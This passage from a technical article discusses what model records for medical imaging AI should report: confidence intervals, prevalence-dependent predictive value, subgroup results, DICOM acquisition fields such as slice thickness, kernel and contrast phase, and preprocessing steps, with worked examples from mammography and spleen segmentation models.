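The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 82% to 98% for 45 of 50. For 49 of 50, its upper limit exceeds 100%. The record should therefore also name the method used to calculate the interval. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared methods across 24 imaging tasks and found that the number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the metric and the task.

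They also distinguish uncertainty about the average score from the spread between patients, which matters for segmentation. Suppose a model's Dice scores for the spleen average 0.94 over 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.93 to 0.95. Testing more patients would narrow that interval but not the spread between patients. A department that wants to know how badly a single outline could go wrong needs the spread, so the record should give both.

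Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, supply almost everything on this list. They ran INSIGHT DBT, a product from the company Lunit that looks for cancer on three-dimensional mammograms, on 163,449 screening exams from four Emory hospitals. As a record entry, one of their results would read:

```
"metric": "sensitivity",
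"threshold": 0.10,
"test_set": "Emory, 4 hospitals, 2013-2020",
"subgroup": "extremely dense breasts",
"cancers": 51,
"value": 0.62,
"interval_95": [0.49, 0.76]
```

### Predictive value and prevalence

Sensitivity starts from patients known to have the disease. A radiologist looking at an alert wants the reverse, the chance that a flagged patient really has it. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on prevalence:

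PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model correctly leaves alone. The FDA works through an invented heart-screening model with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%, at a prevalence of 20%. The table adds two other prevalences, per 10,000 patients:

| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alerts | Predictive value |
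|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 850 | 83% |
| 20% | 1,680 | 1,360 | 55% |
| 1% | 84 | 1,683 | 5% |

The model is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 1%, 19 alerts in 20 are false.

Something similar happened to Lunit's product. Its positive predictive value was 84% in the study behind its FDA clearance, where the figures imply that about half the exams showed cancer. At Emory, where 0.84% of exams showed cancer, it was 8%, or roughly 1,000 correct alerts and 11,500 false ones. It fell even though specificity was higher at Emory, at 93% against 84%. Sensitivity was lower, at 73% against 86%. Sensitivity and specificity also change with the mix of patients.

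Developers often add extra cancers to test sets so that they have enough to measure sensitivity. *Development of a deep learning-based automated diagnostic system (DLADS)* reports a positive predictive value of 63.8% for a Japanese mammography model, on a test set with a cancer prevalence of 24.5%. At Emory's prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 4%. A record should always show the prevalence next to the predictive value, and preferably let readers recalculate the predictive value for their local prevalence.

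### Heming's proposal

The 2019 model card already asked for results by group and by equipment. In medicine, though, researchers looking for bias have mostly compared races and sexes. Heming, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking bias*, argue that clinical model cards should cover more social factors, such as income, education and language, and four kinds of non-social factor:

- Anatomy, such as breast density, build or an unusual spine.
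- Disease, since the same illness can look different by subtype, stage or the patient's immune status.
- Instruments, meaning the make and model of scanner.
- Data source, such as an emergency department or an intensive care unit.

Their best argument concerns breast density. Dense tissue can hide a tumour, and they cite evidence that Asian and Black women have denser breasts on average. A model that does worse on dense breasts may therefore seem racially biased. If a developer corrected its scores by race, Black women with low density would get more false alarms, while White women with dense breasts would still have cancers missed. Correcting the scores for density instead would help both groups.

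Heming and colleagues filled in two cards. They plot each subgroup's result minus the overall result, so a negative value means the model does worse on that subgroup. One card covers a chest X-ray model tested on 197,540 images from a Canadian hospital group. Performance was similar by sex and ancestry, but sensitivity and specificity differed by 23% between a GE machine and a Varian machine.

The gap between a group's result and the overall figure will always look small if the group makes up 90% of the test set, because that group largely determines the overall figure. Cards should therefore report the raw result and the number of patients alongside the gap. Neither card gives the number of patients; one gives the number of X-rays and the other the number of mammogram patches (52,444). Woo and colleagues, who describe what appears to be the same mammography model, report 19,691 patients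 and split the data by patient.

Heming and colleagues accept that good results in every subgroup would not prove a model fair, because the reference standard can be biased. They would rather judge a model by patient outcomes.

### Subgroup differences in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the wider list of factors. Brown-Mulry and colleagues found these sensitivities for Lunit's model:

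| Subgroup | Cancers | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 914 | 83% | 80–85% |
| Non-invasive cancer | 454 | 55% | 50–60% |
| Exams with calcifications | 627 | 66% | 62–69% |
| Extremely dense breasts | 51 | 62% | 49–76% |
| White women | 619 | 77% | 73–80% |
| Black women | 653 | 71% | 67–74% |
| Asian women | 61 | 69% | 57–81% |

The largest gap is between types of cancer. The team, which included Lunit employees and had Lunit funding, concluded that performance was robust across demographic groups. That is fair for AUROC, which was 0.91 for Black women and 0.92 for White women. But the difference between their sensitivities, 71% and 77%, would be significant in a simple test, at least before any correction for the number of subgroups compared. The record should show both metrics so that readers can judge the conclusion themselves.

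Woo and colleagues went further by separating overlapping factors. After they accounted for tissue density, race and age no longer predicted false alarms, while extremely dense tissue made a false alarm about 2.5 times as likely as in the comparison group. Heming and colleagues had argued something similar.

For MRI, the scanner's make seems to affect performance most. *A4-MR* (2026), on a model for brain and liver scans, reports no detectable demographic gap but names scanner vendor as the one consistent source of disparity. One of its datasets included only 43 Black patients, which is hardly enough to detect a difference by race there. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) also found its main gaps between scanner makers, on two types of brain MRI. Most of the training scans came from Siemens machines, and the paper attributes the gaps to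 this imbalance "rather than systematic model failure". A hospital that uses another make could still get worse results.

Other factors don't always explain differences in performance by race. Within one US hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant race difference in false positive rates in 107 of 117 chest X-ray models. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays. In a second hospital, 54 models showed a significant difference, and the typical gap was 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays. When they compared only patients of similar age in the same hospital, with the same X-ray view, 88 models still showed a difference. AUROC did not differ significantly, which suggests that the models ranked images about equally well in each group but gave some groups higher scores overall. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings.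 Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining the model, though they didn't test a fix.

A record that gives a threshold should also say which patients' scans were used to set it. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* reports that false positive rates rose by 130% to 232% when researchers set the thresholds of three commercial-style screening systems on women aged 40 to 49 and then applied them to all ages.

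Developers can't safely assume that one model's results will hold for another. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found better performance for men in all three of its datasets, whereas *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) found slightly better performance for women. The second paper also found a 5% drop in performance on outpatient scans, a category few developers would think to list. Some gaps appear only when software searches for them. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a subgroup of images with support devices, such as tubes, where accuracy was 91% but sensitivity was 15%.

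Other results are reassuring. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, which covers 306,839 UK mammography cases, using AI as the second reader was at least non-inferior to two human readers in every subgroup by age, density and ethnicity. But small subgroups often have too few cancers to show whether performance differs. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. The Siemens machine subgroup had 35, and sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than without it, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. Reporting the cancer count and the interval would describe that result much better than "no significant difference".

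### Private and proprietary data

Developers object that they cannot publish patients' scans, and companies say that their training data are a commercial asset. Werner (2025) reports in *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that some commenters on the draft wanted a route for proprietary models with limited disclosure of training data.

The objection is a good reason to withhold the scans, but none of the fields above requires publishing them. Lunit's training data are private, yet Brown-Mulry and colleagues could report that they comprised about 160,000 exams, 87% from the US and 13% from South Korea, and that 29% showed cancer. They also reported the breakdown by breast density, age and race (85% White, 9% Hispanic and 4% Black). At Emory, 46% of exams were of Black women, so a hospital like Emory would have good reason to ask for a separate test. The description still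 omits the dates, hospitals and scanner makers, though a list of scanner makers seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

Privacy is a more serious problem for small groups. If a hospital scanned only one patient over 90 with a rare disease, a table of age by diagnosis could identify that person. Alderman and colleagues recommend reporting such attributes only as group totals when individual data would put people at risk. A developer can also merge small categories if the record explains the merger. If a hospital never recorded race, the FDA accepts that the information may not exist but asks for an explanation.

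An outsider cannot verify reported distributions. They also usually cover one factor at a time, so readers can't tell from "4% Black" and "53% dense breasts" how many Black women with dense breasts were in the data. A company that won't release more than distributions can still let an outside group test the model on other patients, as Lunit did with Emory.

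## Modality, slice thickness and contrast

Before a model runs, a program can compare the DICOM headers of a hospital's scans with the model's record, as long as both use the same quantities. In contrast, the hospital usually can't verify who was in the developer's test set.

The comparison matters because a model will usually process an unsuitable scan without showing an error message. A segmentation network does arithmetic on a grid of numbers, so it will return an outline even if someone gives an MRI scan to a CT model or a foot scan to an abdominal model.

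### Modality and body part

DICOM stores the modality as a short code in the Modality attribute, which software finds by its tag, the number pair (0008,0060). The codes include CT, MR for magnetic resonance, MG for mammography, and CR or DX for digital X-rays. If the model's record uses the same codes, `"modality": ["CT"]` is enough to keep MRI scans away from a CT model. Such a model relies on the Hounsfield scale, which MRI lacks.

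For X-rays, the modality code leaves out the direction of the beam. Front and side views of a chest share a code but look different, so the card for a model trained on frontal views needs a field for the view. DICOM's View Position attribute records this but can be empty. The free-text Series Description is a poor substitute. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that the description gave the view in only 12,580 of 22,274 cases. In 364 of those, software relying on the text would have treated a side view as a frontal one.

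The body part has its own attribute, Body Part Examined (0018,0015). DICOM's *C.8 Modality Specific Modules* points to a list of defined terms for it, such as CHEST and ABDOMEN, but the entry may be empty and is often wrong. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* attributes these errors to routine scanning, where staff pick a protocol predefined for a particular body part but sometimes, because patients' anatomy varies, pick one meant for a different area.

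Even a correct body part label doesn't show whether the scan covers the whole organ. A chest CT usually includes the top of the spleen, and a model that outlines only that part will report perhaps half the spleen's true volume. The record should therefore state the coverage the model needs, such as "entire spleen". A program can't confirm coverage from the header, but it can check afterwards whether the outline reaches the first or last slice.

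### MRI sequence and field strength

"MRI" covers many kinds of image. The sequence, which is the pattern of radio pulses the scanner sends into the body, determines which tissues look bright. Fluid is dark on a T1-weighted image and bright on a T2-weighted one. FLAIR, a variant of T2 weighting, makes fluid dark so that damage next to the brain's fluid-filled spaces stands out. One patient can have all three in a single visit, and a model trained on only one may have learned the wrong brightness for the other two.

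Developers already treat these images as different inputs. IVADO Medical Imaging's *Pre-trained models* lists two models for finding spinal discs, one for T1-weighted and one for T2-weighted images. Other models need several sequences at once. *config schema*, a template for describing a model's input files, gives an example MRI model with four separately named inputs: `t1`, `flair`, `t1c` (a T1-weighted image taken after a contrast agent is given) and `t2`. The model will still run if a user swaps two of these files.

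RSNA's atlas record for MRSegmentator, a model that outlines organs on MRI, identifies only some of the sequences by name. It lists the four kinds of Dixon image and a fast T2-weighted sequence, but the remaining entries are "AMOS22 MRI sequences" and "TotalSegmentator MRI sequences", so the reader has to look up those two datasets to find out which sequences are meant.

DICOM's *Supplement 58* provides a ready-made list of values for the attribute Acquisition Contrast (0008,9209), including T1, T2, PROTON_DENSITY, FLUID_ATTENUATED, DIFFUSION and UNKNOWN. "Contrast" here means the difference in brightness between tissues, not the use of a contrast agent. The attribute belongs to the newer "enhanced" MRI format. In the older format, which many scanners still produce, a program has to work out the weighting from the pulse timings or the series description.

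The record also needs the magnet's field strength, which DICOM stores in tesla under Magnetic Field Strength (0018,0087). Most hospital MRI scanners operate at 1.5 or 3 tesla. A stronger magnet gives more signal but changes the relative brightness of tissues. MIMIR's record, for example, limits the model to 1.5 tesla.

Even a model trained on varied scans may work better on some than on others. The MRI version of TotalSegmentator was trained on scans that differed in sequence, field strength and slice thickness. A forum reply in *What modalities and protocols TotalSegmentator works with?* argues that this makes limits on the type of scan unnecessary, but adds that results are likely to be better on scans similar to the training data. In another thread, *TotalSegmentator for MRI dataset*, a member of the development team explains that they included many low-resolution scans so that the model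 would work on any sequence. Training only on sharp scans would have made it more accurate on those scans but less robust. That trade-off is sensible, but a user with sharp T1-weighted scans needs to know about it, and a single average over all sequences would hide it.

### Thickness, spacing and resampled spacing

People use "slice thickness" for three different lengths:

| Length | Meaning | Where to find it |
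|---|---|---|
| Slice thickness | Depth of tissue averaged into one slice | Slice Thickness (0018,0050) |
| Slice spacing | Distance between the centres of neighbouring slices | Calculated from Image Position (0020,0032) |
| Resampled spacing | Distance between voxels after software has recalculated the scan on a new grid | Only in the model's documentation |

Slice thickness and spacing are equal when slices lie edge to edge, but often slices are spaced differently. In *difference b/w slice thickness & spacing*, a discussion started by Parsons (2000), one participant gave the example of 3 mm slices whose centres are 10 mm apart. The scan misses the 7 mm of tissue between slices, which is enough to hide a small tumour. In other scans, slices overlap. Taking 5 mm slices every 2.5 mm, for example, produces twice as many slices as are needed to cover the tissue. Each slice still blurs 5 mm of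 tissue together, so a record that gave only the 2.5 mm spacing would make the scan look sharper than it is.

DICOM has an attribute for the spacing too, Spacing Between Slices (0018,0088), but David Clunie, an imaging software developer, advised against relying on it in the same discussion. CT scanners didn't normally send it, and some faulty software had sent the gap between slices instead of the distance between their centres. A later change to the standard made room for the attribute in CT images. Even so, DICOM's *PS3.3 2024c* (2024) keeps it optional, while making the position and orientation of each slice compulsory. Clunie recommended calculating the spacing from those:

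spacing = |(*P*₂ − *P*₁) · (*X* × *Y*)|

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the positions of two neighbouring slices, and *X* and *Y* are the directions of the image's rows and columns. The cross product of *X* and *Y* is perpendicular to the slice, so the formula measures the distance between slices in that direction. For slices that run straight across the body, this is the difference between the two head-to-foot coordinates. Repeating the calculation for every neighbouring pair also helps to find missing slices. If the spacing is 5 mm throughout except for one gap of 10 mm, a slice is probably missing there.

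Resampled spacing is a property of the model's software. Many programs recalculate each scan on a fixed grid before the network processes it (see the next section). The 1.5 mm and 3 mm in the TotalSegmentator record by Wasserthal and colleagues are spacings of this grid. *wholeBody ct segmentation*, a card for a model trained on the same data, lists 1.5 mm as a slice thickness, but this is also the grid spacing.

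These values should go in a field called `resampled_spacing_mm`. If they were entered as `"slice_thickness_mm": [1.5, 3.0]`, a program that compared them with the header would reject a 5 mm scan, or even a 1 mm one, that the software could have resampled. The name `resampled_spacing_mm` also makes clear that the developer hasn't yet said which slice thicknesses work. Resampling a 5 mm scan to 1.5 mm produces more slices, but it can't restore detail that the scanner averaged away.

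Some systems process thick-slice scans differently from thin-slice ones, in which case the record has to give the cut-off. *CT-based AI system for quantitative and integrated management* describes software for severe lung failure that uses a separate network to estimate 1 mm slices for any scan whose slices are more than 2.5 mm apart.

### What a thick slice does to a small nodule

Take a round lung nodule 4 mm across. Suppose that it reads 40 on the Hounsfield scale and that the lung around it reads −850. If the scanner averages evenly over the depth of the slice, then the reading at the nodule's centre is

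reading = (*d* × 40 + (*t* − *d*) × (−850)) / *t*,

where *t* is the slice thickness and *d* is the depth of nodule inside that slice, both in millimetres.

| Slices | Nodule inside the slice | Reading at the centre | Difference from lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1 mm of 1 mm | 40 | 890 |
| 5 mm, nodule inside one slice | 4 mm of 5 mm | −138 | 712 |
| 5 mm, nodule split evenly between two | 2 mm of 5 mm | −494 | 356 |

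In the last row, the nodule has lost 60% of its contrast with the lung. Moving the slices by about 2 mm can turn the second row into the third, so chance determines which one a patient's scan falls in. The loss is greater towards the nodule's edge because there is less nodule to average. Real scanners don't average quite evenly, so the exact values would differ.

A reading of −494 might lead a model to miss the nodule, or to mistake a solid nodule for a "ground-glass" one, a hazy type whose density lies between those of lung and soft tissue. In a spleen, the same averaging affects only the surfaces, mostly at the top and bottom. A slice thickness that is fine for measuring spleens can therefore be too thick for finding small nodules, so a model with several outputs may need a separate limit for each.

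### The same model at several thicknesses

*Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system* tested one detector at three slice thicknesses, on the same 188 nodules each time:

| Slice thickness | Nodules found | Sensitivity | False alarms per scan | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 150 | 79.8% | 2.8 | 46.4% |
| 1 mm | 172 | 91.5% | 5.2 | 34.8% |
| 0.25 mm | 163 | 86.7% | 4.7 | 36.1% |

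Reducing slice thickness from 5 mm to 1 mm increased the number of nodules detected by 22 but nearly doubled the false alarms. Reducing it further to 0.25 mm decreased the number detected by nine. That decrease may be partly due to chance, but the results don't suggest that thinner slices are always better.

The MHub.ai platform's field for slice thickness is a "recommended maximum", but these results show that a maximum gives users little information. If the developer of this detector entered 5 mm, all three kinds of scan would qualify, and users would have no warning that sensitivity varies by almost 12 percentage points among them. Entering 1 mm would exclude hospitals that have only 5 mm scans, although the model still finds four in five nodules on those. A maximum also sets no lower limit. Aidoc's range of 0.625 to 5.0 mm includes one, but a range alone doesn't show how performance changes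 within it.

Many hospitals have only thick slices. According to *Spatial resolution enhancement using deep learning improves chest disease diagnosis*, guidelines recommend slices of 1.5 mm or less for small lung nodules, but 5 mm remains the usual choice in many developing countries. Often the scanner could produce thin slices, but the default settings save only thick ones. A record with results at each thickness gives such a hospital a reason to change the settings.

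Thickness also affects measurements. *Are Quantitative Features of Lung Nodules Reproducible* (2019) compared the volumes of nodules in 23 cases at eight thicknesses from 0.6 to 5 mm. Relative to each nodule's average, volumes were 2.2% higher at 1.5 mm and 4.2% lower at 5 mm. If a patient had a 1.5 mm scan followed by a 5 mm scan, an unchanged nodule would therefore appear about 6% smaller on average. The variation between nodules matters more than this average shift. It was fairly stable below 2 mm but grew quickly above that, reaching a standard deviation of 4.7% at 5 mm. A record for a model that tracks growth should give the tested range and require the same thickness at both visits.

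Not every model is sensitive to slice thickness. *Deep Learning of Unified Region, Edge, and Contour Models* (2020) found no significant difference in Dice scores for lung lobes across 84 scans grouped by slice spacing (up to 1 mm, 1 to 2 mm, and 2 mm or more). This fits the nodule calculation, since lobes are large. But a comparison of 84 scans in three groups can detect only a fairly large difference, and each group contained different patients.

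Tests of slice thickness are often weak because they compare scans from different patients. *Deep Learning-Based Stage-Wise Risk Stratification for Early Lung Adenocarcinoma in CT Images* tested a nodule classifier on one set of thinner-slice scans and one set of thicker-slice scans, using data from four hospitals. Any difference between the two results could come from slice thickness or from differences in the hospitals' scanners or patients.

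Developers can avoid the problem cheaply, because they can make thick slices from thin ones. *Performance analysis of a computer-aided detection system for lung nodules in CT* started with scans at 1.25 mm and downsampled the same cases to three other thicknesses. It also compared three ways of training: on scans of every thickness, on scans that matched the test thickness, and on scans resampled to a single value. The record should therefore cover the thicknesses in the training data as well. For the lung nodule detector, the tested part could read:

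```
"slice_thickness_mm": {
  "tested": [
    {"value": 5.0,  "sensitivity": 0.798, "false_alarms_per_scan": 2.8},
    {"value": 1.0,  "sensitivity": 0.915, "false_alarms_per_scan": 5.2},
    {"value": 0.25, "sensitivity": 0.867, "false_alarms_per_scan": 4.7}
  ]
}
```

A platform that wants a simple search filter can still calculate a minimum and a maximum from this list.

### Reconstruction kernel

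Two CT series can have the same slice thickness and still look different because of the reconstruction kernel, the filter that the scanner's computer applies when it turns X-ray signals into slices. A sharp kernel brings out fine edges, which helps radiologists examine bone, but it also increases noise. A smooth kernel reduces noise but softens the edges. Hospitals often save both versions of a scan, so a program that takes the first series it finds may pick the wrong one.

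DICOM's *PS3.3 2022a* (2022) makes the header attribute for the reconstruction kernel, Convolution Kernel (0018,1210), optional for ordinary CT images. The harder problem is that manufacturers use their own names for kernels. According to CISMeF's *CT Imaging Reconstruction Protocol Element Convolution Kernel*, an entry in a French catalogue of health terms, a soft-tissue kernel might be called B30 on a Siemens scanner, Standard on a GE one and FC03 on a Toshiba. A record that lists only "B30" therefore doesn't help a hospital with GE machines.

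DICOM's *PS3.3 2026c* (2026) defines a broader attribute, Convolution Kernel Group, whose terms include BRAIN, SOFT_TISSUE, LUNG and BONE. A record could list the group for searching and the exact kernels tested for closer matching. Software would still need a table mapping each manufacturer's kernel names to these groups.

The effect of the kernel is easy to isolate because the same raw data can be reconstructed with different kernels. *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models* (2023) describes how a team reconstructed the raw data of 20 patients from a Siemens scanner with seven kernels, ran a segmentation model on each version and compared its outlines with the reference outlines. Only the kernel changed, so it must have caused any difference in Dice score. The study of lung lobes also grouped its scans by kernel (soft, lung and bone)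 and found no significant difference, but again the groups contained different patients. A developer shouldn't assume that the kernel is harmless for small structures or measurements of density.

### Contrast agents and phases

After an injection into a vein, a contrast agent travels through the heart and arteries, then into the organs and veins. A scan catches it at one moment, which radiologists call the phase. The liver protocol in *Contrast phase recognition in liver computer tomography using deep learning* has four:

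| Phase | Time of the scan | Typical appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced | Before the injection | Vessels and organs look similar |
| Arterial | 35–45 seconds after | Arteries are bright |
| Portal venous | 60–75 seconds after | The liver and its veins are bright |
| Delayed | About 3 minutes after | The agent has spread out and is fading |

"With contrast" could mean any of the last three. The spleen, for example, often looks striped in the arterial phase because the contrast agent reaches some parts before others, but it usually looks even by the portal venous phase. A model trained only on portal venous scans might mistake the dark stripes for the organ's edge.

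Time since injection is only a guide to the phase, because blood circulates more slowly in some patients. CISMeF's *portal venous phase* therefore defines the phase by its appearance, with the portal veins at their brightest and the contrast agent also in the veins that drain the liver. Teams also divide the phases differently. *Machine learning-based identification of contrast-enhancement phase of computed tomography scans* splits the arterial phase into early and late. Two radiologists labelled its 2,314 images separately, and a third helped settle their disagreements.

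DICOM's own terms for the phase are in the supplement on enhanced CT. There are ten, and they overlap: a portal venous scan is PORTAL_VENOUS but also POST_CONTRAST. A program that looked for an exact match would reject a suitable scan whose header had the broader term. The following values would suit a model record better, because each is either a specific phase or openly incomplete:

- `none`: no contrast agent in the blood.
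- `arterial_early`, `arterial_late`, `portal_venous`, `delayed`: a known phase.
- `enhanced_phase_unknown`: contrast given, phase not recorded.
- `unknown`: no information either way.

The `unknown` value is essential because developers who build on public datasets may not know which patients received a contrast agent. Without it, they would have to guess or leave the field blank, and readers could easily take a blank to mean `none`.

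The contrast agent's route of administration needs its own field. If a patient has only swallowed the agent, the stomach and bowel appear bright on the scan, but the spleen looks the same as it would without contrast.

### Trained on, accepts, tested on

Records often merge three statements about contrast:

- The training data included contrast-enhanced scans.
- The developer offers the model for contrast-enhanced scans.
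- Someone measured its performance on contrast-enhanced scans.

Any of these can be true without the others. A developer might train on a mixture but test only on unenhanced scans, or train on unenhanced scans and find that the model also works well on enhanced ones. In the forum reply about TotalSegmentator, the second statement is an inference from the first. It may well be right, but it isn't a test result.

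Nürnberg and colleagues define the contrast field in the MHub.ai metadata in two different ways. In the main text of their paper, the field records whether contrast-enhanced images "were used during training", but an appendix describes it as "compatibility with contrast-enhanced images". If a model's entry is `false`, its behaviour on enhanced scans is unknown under the first definition, while the second implies that nobody should use it on them. Users can't tell which definition a contributor used.

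Three separate entries solve this. For an imaginary spleen model, they might be:

```
"contrast": {
  "trained_on": ["none", "portal_venous"],
  "accepts": ["none", "portal_venous", "arterial_late"],
  "tested_on": [
    {"phase": "none", "patients": 80, "dice": 0.93},
    {"phase": "portal_venous", "patients": 80, "dice": 0.95}
  ]
}
```

A reader can see at once from the record that the developer offers the model for late arterial scans but hasn't tested it on any. A program can also detect this and could attach a warning to the model's results on those scans.

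Bone density is the clearest example of why the contrast phase matters. Doctors can estimate it from an abdominal CT taken for another reason, and so find people at risk of fractures without an extra scan. But a contrast agent in the bone's blood vessels raises the Hounsfield readings, which can make weak bone look stronger than it is. *Automated detection of the contrast phase in MDCT* reports that measurements became more accurate when a neural network first identified the phase. This result doesn't show how far a segmentation model's Dice score would fall on scans from an unfamiliar phase.

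A developer could use scans that many hospitals already have to test whether contrast phase affects a model's volume measurements. A four-phase liver examination shows the same spleen four times within a few minutes, during which its true size barely changes. If a model measures 210 ml in the portal venous phase and 160 ml in the arterial phase, the phase has probably caused an error. The test doesn't need an expert to outline the spleen, but it would miss an error that was the same in every phase.

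### Checking the header before a model runs

Hospitals have automated similar checks. *Q-Bot* (Nagy, Krizsan and colleagues, 2021) describes software for nuclear medicine departments that uses DICOM metadata to check whether scans followed the local protocol. MHub.ai's framework also has filter modules that select scans by their attributes, so a platform like this could automatically exclude scans outside a model's limits.

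Each comparison should have three possible outcomes: the scan fits, it doesn't fit, or the header isn't good enough to decide. Suitable rules would depend on how far the program can trust each header entry:

| Record field | Header entry | Can it be empty or missing? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | Modality | No | Stop if the code isn't listed |
| Body part | Body Part Examined | Yes | Warn if it differs, but don't stop |
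| MRI sequence | Acquisition Contrast, or pulse timings in older files | Yes | Stop if it differs; ask if unclear |
| Slice thickness | Slice Thickness | Yes | Stop outside the tested range; inside it, show the nearest result |
| Slice spacing | Image Position | No | Calculate for every pair; stop if uneven |
| Kernel | Convolution Kernel | Yes | Translate into a group; warn if untested |
| Contrast | Contrast/Bolus Agent and route | Yes | If blank, examine the image |

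Contrast is the hardest row to fill in. For ordinary CT images, the DICOM contrast module defines Contrast/Bolus Agent (0018,0010) as a text entry that may be empty. The route and injection times are optional, and the module has no entry for the contrast phase. The enhanced CT format has an entry for the phase and separate entries for whether staff had given the agent and whether the scanner detected it in the image.

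A missing contrast entry is ambiguous. DICOM requires the contrast module in Enhanced CT images only if the patient received a contrast agent. Its absence should mean that no agent was given, but it could also mean that nobody entered the information. In *What is current best practice for contrast metadata capture?* (Doyle, 2025), a user asked how to record contrast that staff inject by hand. Clunie replied that the module belongs in the images even when a separate injection report exists, because without it most if not all current downstream systems couldn't determine whether the patient had received contrast.

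*A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* found that contrast information was missing in more than 42% of cases in each of its two datasets. Where it was present, the route was often unclear. The kernel was missing from only 4 of 963 series in one dataset. At a 42% rate, a department with 300 abdominal scans would have about 126 without contrast information. A program that rejected all of these scans would be unpopular, but accepting them all would leave their contrast status unchecked.

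Research collections can have less complete metadata than hospital archives. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* points out that removing patients' identities from a dataset may also remove metadata that later processing needs. A header check that a developer has tested on complete headers from one hospital may therefore fail on most of a public dataset.

When the header is blank, software can infer the missing details from the image. Orchestrate, the framework that found the 42% gap, does this for CT. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was at least 0.983 for recognising contrast in the body, identifying the kernel type and telling left from right. RSNA's *DeepContrast* describes a smaller model that detects only whether a contrast agent is present. It scores each slice, averages the scores over the scan and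 reports contrast if the average reaches 0.5. Its record covers scans of the head, neck and chest, so the department measuring spleens would be using it out of scope.

AI tools that assign DICOM labels also make mistakes. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* reports that the tool labeled the body part correctly in 36 of 41 head CT cases and contrast incorrectly in one of 42. A hospital that uses such a tool to fill in headers should keep the original entry and mark the new one as an estimate.

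Wrong entries are more dangerous than blank ones because they don't prompt the program to check further. The Orchestrate paper cites earlier work that found false entries in about 15% of images, and body region missing from 32% of series. If a technician's template fills in "no contrast" for a patient who received it, the header and the record will agree, and the model will run on an unsuitable scan. The only automatic defence is to examine every image and compare the result with the header, then have a person review any mismatches.

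## Preprocessing and outputs

Even after a scan passes every header check, other software has to convert it for the network. The hospital has a folder of DICOM files, usually one per slice, while the network needs an array of numbers with a fixed orientation, spacing and scale. If the record describes only the files or only the array, users have to guess how to do the conversion.

A tutorial from MONAI runs a spleen model on a CT scan of 204 slices, starting from the hospital's files. The preparation has five steps:

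| Step | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | Picks one series, stacks its slices and converts stored values to Hounsfield units | Soft tissue reads about 1,000 units too high |
| Orientation | Arranges the axes as they were in training | Left and right swap |
| Resampling | Recalculates the scan on a grid with fixed spacing | The spleen looks stretched or squashed |
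| Intensity scaling | Maps a range of Hounsfield values to 0–1 | Spleen looks like water |
| Cutting into patches | Feeds the network one block at a time and joins the results | Someone shrinks the whole scan to fit one block |

Afterwards the software has to put the outline back on the original grid, so that it lines up with the scan the radiologist sees.

### MONAI's spleen record

The metadata file for this model, MONAI's *Spleen CT Segmentation*, mixes entries about the scan with entries about the network's input:

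| Entry | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | CT | The scan |
| Format | Hounsfield | The scan before scaling |
| Value range | 0 to 1 | The numbers after scaling |
| Spatial shape | 96 × 96 × 96 | One patch |
| Output channels | 0 is background, 1 is spleen | The network's output |
| Mean Dice | 0.961 | Performance, on an unnamed test set |
| Intended use | An example, "not to be used for diagnostic purposes" | Permitted use |
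| Slice thickness, voxel spacing, contrast status | No entry | |

The Hounsfield format and the value range can't both describe the same numbers, because air is −1000 on the Hounsfield scale and the range excludes that value. Each is correct at a different stage of processing, but the MONAI specification for these files has only one input entry for both stages. The specification requires developers to give the version of NumPy, a Python library for arithmetic, but has no field for voxel spacing. Its worked example, an earlier spleen CT record, gives the modality as "MR". Software that checks the file against the specification would accept this error because "MR" is a valid modality.

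The Dice score of 0.961 is probably an average over nine validation scans, because NVIDIA's *monai_spleen_ct_segmentation*, a prose card for the same model, plots the validation Dice and mentions no other test. According to the card, the developers used 32 scans for training and 9 for validation, all from one cancer hospital in New York.

### The intensity window

The missing spacing and the scaling rule are in the model's configuration file, which lists the preprocessing steps for the software to run. It resamples each scan to 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 mm. It then maps the window from −57 to 164 Hounsfield units onto 0 to 1, and sets anything outside the window to the nearer end. For a reading *h* inside the window,

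scaled value = (*h* + 57) / (164 + 57).

With typical readings for each tissue, this gives:

| Tissue | Hounsfield units | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|
| Air | −1000 | 0 |
| Fat | −100 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0.26 |
| Spleen, no contrast agent | 50 | 0.48 |
| Spleen, portal venous phase | 120 | 0.80 |
| Dense bone | 1000 | 1 |

The narrow window maps air and fat to the same value so that soft tissues spread across more of the range. It also increases the effect of contrast agents, which change the spleen's intensity by about a third of that range.

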